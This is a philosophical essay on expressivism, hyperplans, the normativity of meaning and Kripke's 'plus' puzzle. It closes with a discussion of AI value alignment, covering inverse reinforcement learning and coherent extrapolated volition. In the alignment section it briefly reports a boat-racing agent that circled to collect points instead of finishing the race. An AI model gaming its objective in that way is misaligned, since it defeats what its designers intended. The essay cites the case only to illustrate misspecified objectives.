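Gibbard thinks that people who are ideally coherent and know all the naturalistic truths can still disagree. His example is a conflict between one's own interests and other people's. An egoist gives other people's interests no weight for their own sake, while a universalist does. Gibbard holds that both positions satisfy all the formal requirements on normative thought. He concludes that normative truth goes beyond the facts.

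Schroeder distinguishes three ways of explaining why people's plans might converge, which he calls high-octane, low-octane and medium-octane. A high-octane explanation shows that what a claim means commits every rational thinker to accepting it, or at least to not denying it. He says that for expressivists like Gibbard, supervenience and the laws of logic have explanations of this kind. These claims already hold on every hyperplan, so agreement about them does not eliminate any of the nine.

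Schroeder does not think a high-octane explanation could cover even "It is wrong to torture people for fun". He says that people who deny this are evil, but they need not have misunderstood any words or failed to follow through on their own commitments.

Low-octane explanations appeal to evolution, history or culture. Cooperation helped our ancestors survive, which may be why so few people approve of torture for fun. But Schroeder explains in a similar way why people have nearly always believed that they have stronger duties to those nearby than to those far away, a belief he thinks is almost certainly false. Evolution favoured helping neighbours in small groups, but not distant strangers. These explanations show what caused people to agree, without showing that they were right. If everyone came to accept h1 because of how humans evolved, the other eight hyperplans would still be coherent.

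A medium-octane explanation shows that some plans are bad in a way that anybody can recognise, whatever else she plans. Schroeder illustrates this with noughts and crosses. Anyone who wants to win, or at least not to lose, can see that most strategies do worse than others, so players tend to converge on the better ones. Several strategies remain, because this aim does not dictate every move. The explanation works only for people who share the aim.

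This idea explains much of Holmes's case. Suppose that Moriarty will certainly kill him if he stays. Most people have plans for the future, and being killed would frustrate nearly all of them. If Holmes wants to go on solving crimes, a plan to stay defeats his purposes, and he should accept h1, h2 or h3. But he might prefer to face Moriarty and die rather than run away. Staying would not frustrate that preference, and knowing every fact about his death would not make his plan to stay incoherent. Excluding that plan requires the normative claim that survival is worth more than courage.

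If "rational" is itself normative, a person who accepts h1 can also win the argument by definition. She can declare that only planners who accept h1 are ideally rational, and then truthfully say, by her own standards, that all ideally rational people agree. Chalmers gets the same result when he makes "rational" relative to a standard. This doesn't help a reader who has not yet chosen a hyperplan. She needs to know whether coherence and full information alone would make all planners agree.

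Nobody has proved that convergence would fail. Chalmers offers this as an intuition, and Gibbard's case of the egoist and the universalist supports it without proving it. Kantians, for example, hope to show that consistent willing by itself excludes egoism. If they succeeded, and if the same method left only one hyperplan, normative truths would be neutrally scrutable. This would not refute expressivism, because expressivism is a theory of what normative judgments are, and these judgments could still be plans even if only one complete plan were coherent. Expressivism therefore needs the further premise that more than one hyperplan is coherent to imply that facts alone leave open what ought to be done.

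### From PQTI to all non-moral truths

Hunt's other objection concerns the base from which Chalmers derives moral truths. Chalmers says in the book that one could ask whether moral truths are scrutable from PQI (PQTI without the "that's all" clause), but that it is easier to ask whether they are scrutable from *non-moral* truths, which he then discusses. Hunt objects that non-moral truths include much more than PQTI. They include mathematical, modal, social and intentional truths, as well as truths about beauty and about what people have reason to believe. Most of these are on Chalmers's own list of hard cases.

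Chalmers treats other hard cases similarly. He suggests, for instance, that truths about language are scrutable from truths that are not about language. Hunt worries that the procedure is circular if the argument for each hard case assumes success with all the others.

The packing example shows how such a circle could arise. Since every hyperplan permits at least one act, packing is the thing to do if and only if staying is not okay. A reasoner who knows the facts and either of these claims can therefore derive the other, but neither claim is scrutable from the facts alone.

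Chalmers can avoid this problem if he can order the hard cases so that each can be derived from the ones before it. A priori conditionals chain together, so if PQTI implies all the intentional truths, those imply the social truths, and those imply the moral truths, then PQTI implies the moral truths. Hunt shows that Chalmers needs such an order, but doesn't show that none exists. He is right that the need is pressing for most of the views in the survey. A relativist needs truths about people's standards, which are social and psychological. A sensibility theorist needs truths about what people's emotions are directed at. Hunt concludes that scrutability from PQTI is obvious only on anti-realism, since there are then no moral truths to derive.

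The objection is more serious for normative truths that are not moral. Following Nye, Gibbard explains wrongness in terms of fitting feelings of obligation. Claims about which feelings are fitting are not moral claims, in the narrow sense of "moral" that concerns right and wrong. So a reasoner who knew all the non-moral truths, including those about fitting feelings, could derive that betraying Holmes to Moriarty is wrong. But for Gibbard, claims about fitting feelings are plan-laden, and PQTI does not neutrally imply them. On this account, moral truths are scrutable from non-moral truths but not from PQTI, which is the gap that Hunt says Chalmers overlooks.

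The expressivist's result also holds for a larger base. If we add every mathematical, social and psychological truth to PQTI, all nine hyperplans remain, as long as the added truths are purely factual. Such truths were already part of the world in each fact-plan world. The distinction that matters for Gibbard is therefore between factual and plan-laden claims, whether or not the plan-laden ones are moral. Intentional truths are a harder case than the rest of Hunt's list, because they are factual only if what people mean by their words and thoughts is not itself a normative matter.

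## Gibbard's later claim that meaning is itself normative, from 2012

Hunt noted that Chalmers would have to derive truths about what people mean and think, among other truths, on the way to morality. In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard made that step harder by arguing that claims about meaning are themselves normative. If Watson says that a Frenchman's word "chien" means dog, he makes a claim about which sentences the Frenchman ought to accept. On Gibbard's account, a claim about what someone ought to accept expresses a plan, so claims about meaning are plan-laden.

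Gibbard told Marshall that the claim that meaning is normative is about the concept of meaning, not its nature. As with "good", a word's having the meaning it does may still consist in natural facts. Facts about how a person uses a word are reasons to accept some sentences containing it and reject others, just as a threatening sky is a reason to carry an umbrella.

### Kripke's puzzle about "plus"

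The thesis grew out of a puzzle in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose Watson has done many sums, always with numbers below 57, and now answers 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. A sceptic tells him he should have said 5, given what he has always meant by "plus". The sceptic claims Watson meant "quaddition", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks which fact about Watson proves the sceptic wrong.

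1. Watson's past answers don't, because they fit quaddition exactly as well as addition.
2. His dispositions look more promising, since he was disposed to answer 125 before anybody asked. But he has dispositions about only finitely many numbers, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it departs from addition only beyond those.
3. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If Watson tends to forget to carry the one, he will often give wrong answers, yet he still means addition by "plus".
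4. Kripke concludes that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact. They bear on what Watson *will* answer, whereas what he means bears on what he *should* answer.

Boghossian (2022), in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, thinks the last step is too quick. A defender of the dispositional account can appeal to what Watson would say in ideal conditions, where he makes no mistakes, and count any other answer as an error.

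Gibbard takes Kripke's "should" literally. Someone who says that Watson means addition is planning to accept "68 + 57 = 125" for the case of being Watson, with Watson's training and habits. The sceptic plans to accept "68 + 57 = 5" for the same case. The two need not disagree about any fact in Watson's past. This explains why the search for a decisive fact fails, but not what is wrong with the sceptic's plan. Gibbard leaves that to a substantive theory of meaning, and the plans he favours follow a speaker's dispositions fairly closely. He told Marshall that he lectured on Kripke's puzzle in 1991, got stuck on the positive theory, and needed two decades to finish the book.

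### How plans could give words their meanings

Whether someone ought to accept a sentence depends on both her evidence and the sentence's meaning, so Gibbard has to separate the two. In his 2009 lecture, he does this with a device that goes back to Carnap, which he illustrates with phlogiston, the substance early chemists invoked to explain burning and rust. He divides phlogiston theory into the claim that something fits the theory's description of phlogiston and the claim that if anything fits that description, phlogiston does. Modern chemists reject the first claim, but anyone who understands the word accepts the second. On Gibbard's account, a speaker means phlogiston by a word if she ought to accept the second claim, stated using that word, whatever her evidence.

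In Gibbard's account, words get their meanings in sequence, starting with logical words and words tied closely to experience. A word means "if", for example, partly because nobody ought to accept a conditional and its first clause while rejecting its second. Modus ponens, which gave the emotivists so much trouble, is therefore part of a plan for using that word.

A speaker translates a foreign word by comparing two kinds of plan. Suppose Watson imagines that he is about to become the French-speaking Pierre, who has a dog in plain sight. Watson plans to accept his own English sentence "That's a dog" about the situation he is about to enter, and to accept "Voici un chien" once he *is* Pierre. Watson's belief that "chien" means dog consists partly in plans of these two kinds matching.

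The theory is most useful where translators disagree, as they might about what a physicist of 1880 meant by "mass". Newtonian physicists held that force equals mass times acceleration, and also that force equals the rate of change of momentum (mass times velocity). These laws are equivalent if mass is constant, but on the version of Einstein's theory that Gibbard uses, mass increases with velocity and they are not equivalent. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that there was no fact of the matter about what the physicist meant. Gibbard thinks that the question is which sentences to accept if one is that physicist and has the evidence for Einstein's theory. Two historians could agree about everything the physicist ever said or was disposed to say and still answer that question differently.

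### Two questions that the facts leave open

If Gibbard is right, a reader with the Cosmoscope must settle how to translate words as well as what to do. Suppose a foreign traveller tells Holmes, "Packing is blick," where "blick" could mean either "the thing to do" or "what most people would do". Most people in Holmes's place would stay. With the facts fixed, there are three possible plans for Holmes (only pack, only stay, or either) and two for translating the traveller, which makes six hyperplans.

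Packing is the thing for Holmes to do on two of the six hyperplans, and "blick" means "the thing to do" on three. What the traveller said is true only on the one hyperplan where both hold. The Cosmoscope can replay every conversation the traveller ever had, but that rules out none of the six hyperplans. PQTI therefore leaves open what other people mean by "good" as well as what is good.

This result also affects Chalmers's test for verbal disputes. To apply the test when Watson and Holmes agree on all the facts but still argue about packing, we need to know whether they mean the same thing by "ought". On Gibbard's later view, that question is also plan-laden. An expressivist can avoid this complication by accepting an account of content that uses no normative notions, like Yalcin's. The facts would then settle what the traveller meant, though not whether Holmes ought to pack.

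### Baker on disagreement about meaning

Gibbard thinks that "means" is normative mainly because of a kind of disagreement. Jenny applies the word "green" to all and only green things. Her neighbours apply it to green things before a certain date and to blue things afterwards. One philosopher, Jerry, thinks that Jenny's own dispositions determine what she means, so her word means green. Another, Tyler, thinks that her community's dispositions do, so it means green before that date and blue afterwards. They agree on every fact about Jenny and her neighbours, yet their dispute seems genuine. Disputes about what is good follow the same pattern, so Gibbard infers that "means" is normative too.

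In *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*, Baker replies that the pattern is too common to support the inference. Two people might know everything about how a human organism develops and still disagree about when the person began to exist, or know all about the Pope and still disagree about whether he is a bachelor. Nobody concludes that "bachelor" is normative. People can use a word competently without being able to state the rule they follow, just as they can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar, so they can have real disputes about the rule.

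Baker thinks normative words differ from others in how extreme the disagreement can be. In an example from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, a missionary meets cannibals who use "good" to commend things, as he does, but apply it to collecting skulls. He and the cannibals still seem to disagree about what is good. Baker then sends Jerry and Tyler to an island with a machine that shows every fact except the normative and semantic ones. A cannibal there looks at the display and says that Jenny's word "green" means red, although neither Jenny nor her neighbours ever apply it to anything red. He seems to be using "means" in some other sense rather than proposing a daring theory of meaning.

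Baker explains the difference by saying that a theory of meaning has to explain much of how people actually talk, while a theory of goodness need not explain how anybody behaves. An expressivist has trouble respecting this constraint on theories of meaning, because people can plan almost anything. In Gibbard's terms, the cannibal plans to accept "That's green" if he is Jenny and is looking at a ripe tomato. The plan is mad but consistent, so Gibbard seems to have to count the cannibal as disagreeing with Jerry and Tyler about meaning.

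This is good evidence that "means" does not work quite as "good" does. Gibbard conceded to Marshall that he has no conclusive argument against analysing meaning in scientific terms, and that a naturalistic reform of the concept might be more fruitful. Baker's cannibal example also suggests that the facts about use come much closer to settling what people mean than to settling what they ought to do. The Cosmoscope may not settle whether Jerry's or Tyler's translation of Jenny's word is correct, but it does rule out translating the word as "red".

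### Whether the "ought" comes from meaning or from belief

Boghossian distinguishes two theses in Gibbard's book. The weak thesis is that claims about meaning imply claims about what one ought to do or believe, without any other normative assumption. The strong thesis adds that normative and naturalistic concepts together can completely define meaning. Gibbard supports the weak thesis with the example of the word "nothing". Nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white, and he thinks this follows from what "nothing" means.

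Boghossian thinks it follows from what belief is. People ought to believe what they have undefeated evidence for, and everyone has such evidence that the two claims can't both be true. Hopes and desires can have the same contents as beliefs, but different norms apply to them, if any do, so it is more natural to derive each norm from the attitude than from the shared content. Meaning also doesn't directly govern what people say. If Watson means addition by "plus" and wants to mislead a creditor, he may have every reason not to say "125".

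To get from belief to the meanings of words, Gibbard borrows the philosopher Paul Horwich's idea that believing something amounts to accepting a sentence of one's own language. Boghossian objects that infants and animals have beliefs without a language. Even an adult who looks around a room forms dozens of beliefs without accepting an English sentence for each.

Boghossian's objection defeats the argument from "nothing", though he allows that Gibbard meant the argument only as preliminary support. The objection doesn't show that claims about people's minds are purely factual. Boghossian himself holds that understanding the concept of belief requires understanding that a false belief is defective. An expressivist who agrees with him has to ask whether "Holmes believes that Moriarty is coming" is partly plan-laden, even though it looked as factual as any sentence in the packing example.

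### How meanings explain what people say

Horwich (2022), in *Obligations of Meaning*, agrees with Gibbard about a great deal, including the importance of a speaker's basic tendencies to use a word. They disagree about whether an "ought" comes between those tendencies and the meaning. For Gibbard, Watson's tendencies make it the case that he ought to use "plus" in a certain way, and his meaning addition by "plus" consists in that "ought". Horwich explains the meaning directly by the tendencies, without the "ought".

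His main reason is that meanings explain behaviour. Watson says "125" partly because of what he means by "plus", and other people work out what he means from what he says. A tendency to use a word in a certain way can explain thousands of particular remarks, but how Watson *ought* to use the word doesn't seem able to cause him to say anything.

Gibbard replies that natural facts constitute the "ought", so whatever those facts explain, the "ought" explains too. Horwich points out that if one thing explains two others, it doesn't follow that either explains the other. Gibbard's reply works only if the tendency to use a word in a certain way constitutes the norm for using it, as being H2O constitutes being water. But scientists accept identities of that kind because the underlying property explains the familiar symptoms, and nobody argues in that way for "Killing is wrong" or "If people tend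 to use a word like this, they ought to". Horwich therefore thinks Gibbard adds the claim about constitution only to save his theory.

Gibbard has another answer, given to Marshall, that doesn't rely on constitution. He treats meaning as a cause in the same way he treats the badness of slavery as one. "He said it because 'chien' means dog" can identify a cause for hearers who share a plan for translating French. The answer works better for meaning than for morality, because people agree much more about how to translate "chien" than about how to live.

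Horwich also explains why meaning seems to bring obligations with it, without appealing to any special normativity. English speakers ought to use "true" in a certain way. If a French word translates "true", French speakers ought to use it in the corresponding way. The norm first applies to our own word, and translation extends it to theirs. This explanation is simpler than Gibbard's and fits the data about as well.

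### The circularity objection

Expressivists explain what "ought" means by describing a state of mind. If "means" is itself normative, their explanation is a normative claim, and by their own theory it expresses a plan. Dreier (2022), in *The Normative Explanation of Normativity*, examines what happens to expressivism if meaning is normative. Gibbard had asked in 2009 whether this circularity ruins his theory, and answered by applying the theory to itself.

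Gibbard says that his claim about "ought" amounts to a plan for using the word, which is to treat accepting "I ought not to kick that dog" as equivalent to adopting the plan not to kick it. Readers can test the claim by checking whether they plan to use the word this way. Gibbard uses a similar test on an egoist who announces that by "ought" he just means "would be most gratifying". Gibbard imagines that he is about to become this man and plans not to torment chickens, even when tormenting them would be most gratifying. If he would then reject the egoist's sentence "One ought to torment the chicken", he rejects the egoist's account of what the egoist means by "ought".

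The same treatment softens a claim that had caused trouble in 2003. Gibbard no longer insists that someone who decides against doing something can't fully believe she ought to do it. He holds that her belief and her decision contradict each other, and that calling them contradictory is itself a claim that she ought not to combine them. A smoker can then sincerely think she ought to stop and still light another cigarette, though she is irrational to do so. A smoker who thinks she ought to stop but has never felt any urge to do so remains difficult for Gibbard, because he still expects the belief to bring a strong tendency to act on it.

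Horwich dismisses one version of the circularity worry, which is that saying what "means" means requires first knowing how words get their meanings, and finding that out requires knowing what "means" means. He replies that people already understand the word, so they can test theories of meaning against the many firm opinions they express with it, and then apply the best theory to "means" itself.

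Boghossian raises a harder version of the problem. Expressivists contrast normative words with purely factual ones. If meaning is normative, that contrast is also a matter of plans, though we would expect an expressivist to want it to be a matter of fact.

The circle doesn't make the theory empty. One can describe planning in ordinary psychological terms, without the word "ought", and the normative claim enters only when one adds that "ought" expresses this state. But Gibbard had promised in 2003 to explain normative beliefs without using normative facts at the outset, and on Dreier's proposal that promise separated quasi-realists from realists. The circle makes the promise much harder to keep, which blurs the line between expressivism and its old rival, non-naturalism. Gibbard seems content with this. He ended the 2009 lecture by saying that a non-naturalist could accept his position, and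 that he reads the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon as accepting it.

### Golub on what "wrong" refers to

One can hold that what normative words refer to is a normative question without saying the same of words like "plus" and "dog". Golub takes this narrower view in *Normative reference as a normative question* to defend naturalism, which identifies normative properties with natural ones. Naturalists have to explain how people who apply "wrong" to very different acts can be talking about one property. Schroeter and Schroeter demanded the same explanation from Gibbard.

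Golub uses two cases. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the first, in which people on Earth apply "wrong" to acts that fail to maximise utility, while people on a twin planet apply it to acts that violate Kant's categorical imperative. The word guides choice and criticism in the same way on both planets. In the second case, a community bases its whole moral code on preserving honour and eliminating impurity. Golub wants to say that all these people have our concept of wrongness, that their word refers to the same property as ours, and that what is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

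Earlier naturalists could not secure all of this. Richard Boyd held that "wrong" refers to whatever property regulates its use in the right way, but in the honour community either a different property does so or none does. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord used the best moral theory to determine which properties are candidates, but still required the right one to regulate people's use of the word. David Brink dropped that requirement and held that speakers refer to whatever makes acts justifiable to one another, because that is what they intend to pick out. But he didn't explain what makes the honour community's concept of "justifiable" the same as ours.

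Golub answers with a combination called quasi-naturalism. On this view, a concept is the concept of wrongness because of its practical role, such as its connection with blame and with deciding what to do. "Genocide is wrong" expresses both disapproval of acts that have a certain property and the belief that genocide has that property. Golub also treats reference as minimalists treat truth. Asking what "wrong" refers to on the twin planet is just asking which acts are wrong there, and only moral argument can answer that.

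The added belief lets Golub state naturalism in a way that Gibbard cannot. For Golub, "Wrongness is failing to maximise utility" expresses disapproval of acts with a certain property and the belief that this property is failing to maximise utility. On a pure expressivist view, that claim is hard to distinguish from the weaker claim that the wrong acts are always the ones that fail to maximise utility. Gibbard can accept this because his notion of a property is undemanding.

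Schroeter and Schroeter wanted a neutral account of why everyone's "ought" picks out the same property, and Golub doesn't offer one. On Golub's view, the honour community may be almost completely ignorant of what its own word refers to. Golub accepts this consequence and says that normative words differ from descriptive ones in this respect. The result is odd for a theory of reference, but people who argue with such a community already assume something like it when they tell its members that they are mistaken about which acts are wrong.

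For the reader with the Cosmoscope, a word's practical role is a matter of fact. She can watch the members of the honour community blame one another, feel their shame, and conclude that their word means "wrong", but she still can't tell from the display which acts the word is true of. Unlike Gibbard's 2012 thesis, this result doesn't require the facts to leave open what Jenny means by "green".

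## What an AI system could learn about values from a factual world model

An AI system that has learned from human writing and behaviour is in much the same position as the reader who watches the honour community through the Cosmoscope. Suppose that its world model, which is its internal picture of how things are and what would happen if they changed, is complete and accurate. The system could then try to do three things with it:

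- predict what people call good, such as whether most people would say that Holmes ought to pack
- infer what people want, such as whether Holmes wants to live
- judge what to do, such as whether Holmes ought to pack

For an expressivist, the first two tasks concern the factual half of a fact-plan world, so a good enough factual model can be enough for them. The third also needs a plan, because even a complete description of the world is compatible with hyperplans that differ on packing.

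Work on "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, often fails to distinguish these tasks. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) and found that definitions of the term were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as things a system might align with. He argued that studying what people do or already believe cannot by itself show what we ought to do, because people could be mistaken.

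Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, had put a similar argument in logical form. If a set of premises fully supports a normative conclusion, at least one of the premises must be normative. The premise "Machines ought to have our values" would meet this requirement, but they think it is a bad premise, because most people cheat a little and people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. A robot wheelchair that learned from considerate pedestrians kept to the right, but on a crowded New York street it would have learned to jostle.

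This argument is about what follows by logic. Scrutability doesn't require logical entailment, so an expressivist still needs the premise that more than one complete plan is coherent.

### Predicting what people call good

Language models already do the first task fairly well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys evidence that larger models match human moral and political values more closely than smaller ones, and that readers can find their moral advice as good as professional ethicists'. Researchers have also used a weighted sum of a model's internal activity to identify which moral concern a text involves, even though nobody trained the model specifically on morality.

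According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, the models favour the Western norms that dominate their training text. When a model is used to predict what people in general would say, this bias leads to factual errors, which better data could correct.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an experiment that induced emotions in seven models before asking them how acceptable various acts were. Positive emotions made the models more lenient and negative ones made them harsher, enough to reverse up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, though more capable models were less susceptible. The models may have learned this pattern from human authors, whose feelings affect their judgments. If so, the shift may be a success at the first task, because an accurate prediction of cheerful people's verdicts should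 be as lenient as the verdicts themselves. But copying human behaviour more accurately won't settle whether a good mood *ought* to affect the verdict, which is a question for the third task.

### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. It looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, that would explain a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot identify the reward function of somebody whose rationality is unknown.

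Armstrong and Mindermann call the full record of what a person does in each situation his policy, π. A "planner", p, turns a reward function, R, into a policy. (The planner is a way of choosing, with all the person's skill, biases and bad habits, not a plan in Gibbard's sense.) A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person more would not help.

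Suppose Moriarty is coming, Holmes will live if he packs and die if he stays, and he packs. At least three explanations fit:

| What Holmes wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| to live | takes the option he values most | packs |
| to die | takes the option he values least | packs |
| neither | packs from habit, whatever he values | packs |

Suppose he has one of three reward functions: he prefers living, prefers dying or doesn't care. A planner assigns either packing or staying to each reward function, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and reward function. His packing fits 12 of these pairs, four for each reward function. Watching him pack therefore rules out half the pairs but tells us nothing about which reward function he has.

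The general proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. This planner therefore fits the policy when paired with any reward function.

Scientists usually deal with too many hypotheses by preferring the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann tested that remedy. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued as follows:

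1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy from it in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the "habit" pair from it in one short step, so that pair is about as simple as any pair can be. The same goes for a pair on which Holmes is perfectly rational and wants, in every situation, to do exactly what he does.
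3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes one more short step. So if Holmes wants to live and chooses well, the hypothesis that he wants to die and chooses badly is about equally simple.
4. The pair that matches our own view of Holmes has to specify which of his acts are mistakes. They argue that this makes it more complex than the "habit" pair.

Simplicity therefore favours the wrong explanation, or at best doesn't distinguish the right one from its opposite. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages and admit that defining "reasonable" is an open problem.

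Ambiguity about a person's reward function could lead an AI system to serve that person badly. A system's "regret" is how much worse it does, on the person's real reward function, than the best it could have done. If the system knows nothing about that function, then for any policy it adopts, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Why this is not the expressivist's point

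Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that facts about behaviour don't settle facts about what an agent wants. They present it as an instance of Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". But whether Holmes wants to live is a fact about Holmes, and a world in which he wants to live differs from one in which he wants to die, even if he packs in both. The Cosmoscope also gives the reader much more than behaviour, since she can inspect his brain and feel his dread.

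Settling all the facts about what Holmes wants and how well he chooses would still leave the expressivist's gap between facts and what ought to be done. A reader who knows that Holmes wants to live and chooses well may still think that he ought to stay and protect his landlady. His reward function counts as an "ought" only for someone who already plans to give him what he wants.

The two problems meet on one view of the mind. If we assign desires to Holmes by assuming that he is rational, as Lewis proposed, and if "rational" is normative, then saying what he wants is partly plan-laden, much as saying what he means is on Gibbard's later theory. But the "normative assumptions" that Armstrong and Mindermann say a system needs are just assumptions about the planner or the reward function that we can't learn from observing behaviour. Many of them could be ordinary psychological claims, such as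 that people seldom choose what they value least. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that designers could use people's judgments about when others are being irrational, which often agree.

### What later work has answered

Researchers have made progress mainly by making assumptions about the planner. A common one is that people choose an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them. If Holmes packs on nine out of ten similar evenings, the odds are 9 to 1, so packing is worth about 2.2 units (ln 9) more to him than staying. With the reversed planner, the same evenings would imply a difference of −2.2, but the assumption excludes that planner.

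Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out precisely which reward functions remain indistinguishable under this assumption and two other standard ones. They also derived exactly how far a real person can depart from the assumed planner before the inference fails.

Real people do depart from it. Suppose Holmes resolves each night to pack in the morning, and each morning stays by the fire. An algorithm that assumes only random slips will infer that he prefers the fire to his life, while one that allows for procrastination can infer that he wants to live but keeps putting off packing. Skalse and Abate report that other researchers have built this sort of bias into their algorithms, and that a 2021 experimental study found that wrong assumptions about the planner can cause large errors, which shrink as the assumptions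 improve. A 2019 attempt to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward function, ran into serious practical difficulties.

None of this overturns the 2017 theorem, which concerns an observer who must learn both parts from one stream of behaviour. Skalse and Abate think no one will ever fully remove the ambiguity or get the planner exactly right outside very narrow domains. The second task is therefore hard in practice, but better psychology makes it easier. Better psychology would not complete the third task, because the system would still need a plan.

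### A plan from the designers

The designers could give the system a plan directly, as a set of rules or an objective. The system would then use its world model to find out which situation it is in and apply the plan, without having to derive an "ought" from the model.

But no designer can write down a hyperplan. Suppose the system's only relevant rule is to get people away from anyone coming to kill them. In the packing example, only h1, h2 and h3 fit this rule. They differ on what Holmes should do if Moriarty is not coming, so the rule does not settle that case.

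A precise objective avoids such gaps but may not be what the designers meant. Gabriel describes an agent that researchers trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He also asks who has the right to choose the plan, given how widely people differ. That question is normative, so the designers can't use a factual model to answer it either.

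A natural way to fill the gaps is to have the system predict what its designers would say about each new case. But doing what they would say is a further plan, and they may regret giving the system that plan if they would answer carelessly.

### A rule to follow what people would endorse on reflection

The system could instead do what people would endorse if they were better informed and had thought longer. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI system would act on the wishes humanity would have under those conditions. An accurate world model could in principle predict what people would say after a year of calm discussion with full information, since that is largely a factual question.

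The plan-laden step comes earlier, when somebody decides that the system should follow the answer. The designers may refuse to defer to a more reflective humanity, just as Watson may refuse to defer to his reflective self. The designers also have to say what counts as reflection. If they describe it in factual terms, such as a year of discussion, they are planning to defer to people who have gone through that particular process. If they describe it as whatever makes people wiser, the system needs a view about wisdom before it can run the calculation.

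The rule also has to deal with people who still disagree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises coherent extrapolated volition for treating all moral disagreement as a result of misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that our best selves would reject. This is a strong objection if people like Gibbard's egoist and universalist can still disagree after ideal reflection. A majority vote is not a safe substitute. Kim and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania constitutional convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

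Even when people agree on a value, their agreement may not settle what an AI system should do. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, imagines a world of two people, Alice and Bob, who both value fairness, and an AI system that adopts whatever values everyone shares. Fairness requires the system to treat the two alike, but it can do so by letting both have cake and pie or by letting neither have any. Worley also notes that the designers must have given the system the norm of adopting shared values.

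Gabriel proposed in 2020 that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral principles. This is politically sensible, and an expressivist can support it. But calling principles fair is a normative judgment, and a dictator who understands every fact about them can still refuse to adopt them.

### Weights over fact-plan worlds

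A more cautious system could avoid committing to one plan by giving each fact-plan world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Its confidence in a sentence would be the total weight of the fact-plan worlds where the sentence holds. Suppose it knows that Moriarty is coming, and puts 0.6 on the hyperplans that require packing, 0.1 on those that require staying and 0.3 on those that permit either. Its confidence is then 0.6 that packing is the thing to do and 0.9 that packing is okay.

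This design may seem to let a system learn values from facts. Suppose, for simplicity, that Holmes is required either to pack or to stay, and that the system doesn't yet know whether thoughtful people would approve of his packing. The table gives three sets of starting weights. The last column shows the system's confidence, after learning that thoughtful people approve, that Holmes must pack.

| System | Approve, must pack | Approve, must stay | Disapprove, must pack | Disapprove, must stay | Confidence in "must pack" afterwards |
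|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indifferent to approval | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| trusting | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| distrustful | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each system starts out evenly divided about whether Holmes must pack, learns the same fact and updates correctly. They reach different conclusions because only one treats the approval of thoughtful people as a guide to what to do. A system can therefore learn values from facts, but only because its starting weights already connect the two, and choosing those weights is plan-laden.

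The system also has to act on its weights. Suppose it puts 0.8 on plans on which staying is better than packing by 1 unit, and 0.2 on plans on which staying is worse by 10 units. The expected value of staying relative to packing is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the system should advise Holmes to pack, although it is fairly confident that staying is better. If staying were worse by only 3 units on the second group of plans, the total would be +0.2 and the advice would change. Gibbard's hyperplans only sort options into permitted and forbidden, so they contain no such units. The designers would have to add them, along with a way of comparing units between plans that value different things.

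### Normative uncertainty for expressivists

It is also unclear what the weights would represent in an expressivist's account of the mind. If thinking that Holmes ought to pack is a plan or a desire, the expressivist has to explain what being 60% sure of it is. *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (Smith 2009, first published in 2002) made this difficulty prominent. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) sets out the three ways in which Smith thinks evaluative judgments vary: certitude, or how confident the person is; robustness, or how stable that confidence is under new information; and importance, or how desirable the person takes the thing to be.

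Watson may be certain that Holmes ought to return a borrowed umbrella, which hardly matters, and only fairly sure that Holmes ought to pack, which matters a great deal. The expressivist needs desires to vary in three ways, but they vary only in strength and stability.

One reply identifies confidence with the strength of a person's motivation relative to her other desires. Ridge once held a version of this view but abandoned it, largely because of objections that Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson published in 2009 (Ridge 2018, *Normative certitude for expressivists*). Confidence has a maximum, which is certainty, but a desire can always be stronger. The view also absurdly implies that falling in love makes a person less confident in all her moral judgments, because her powerful new desires make her other desires relatively weaker.

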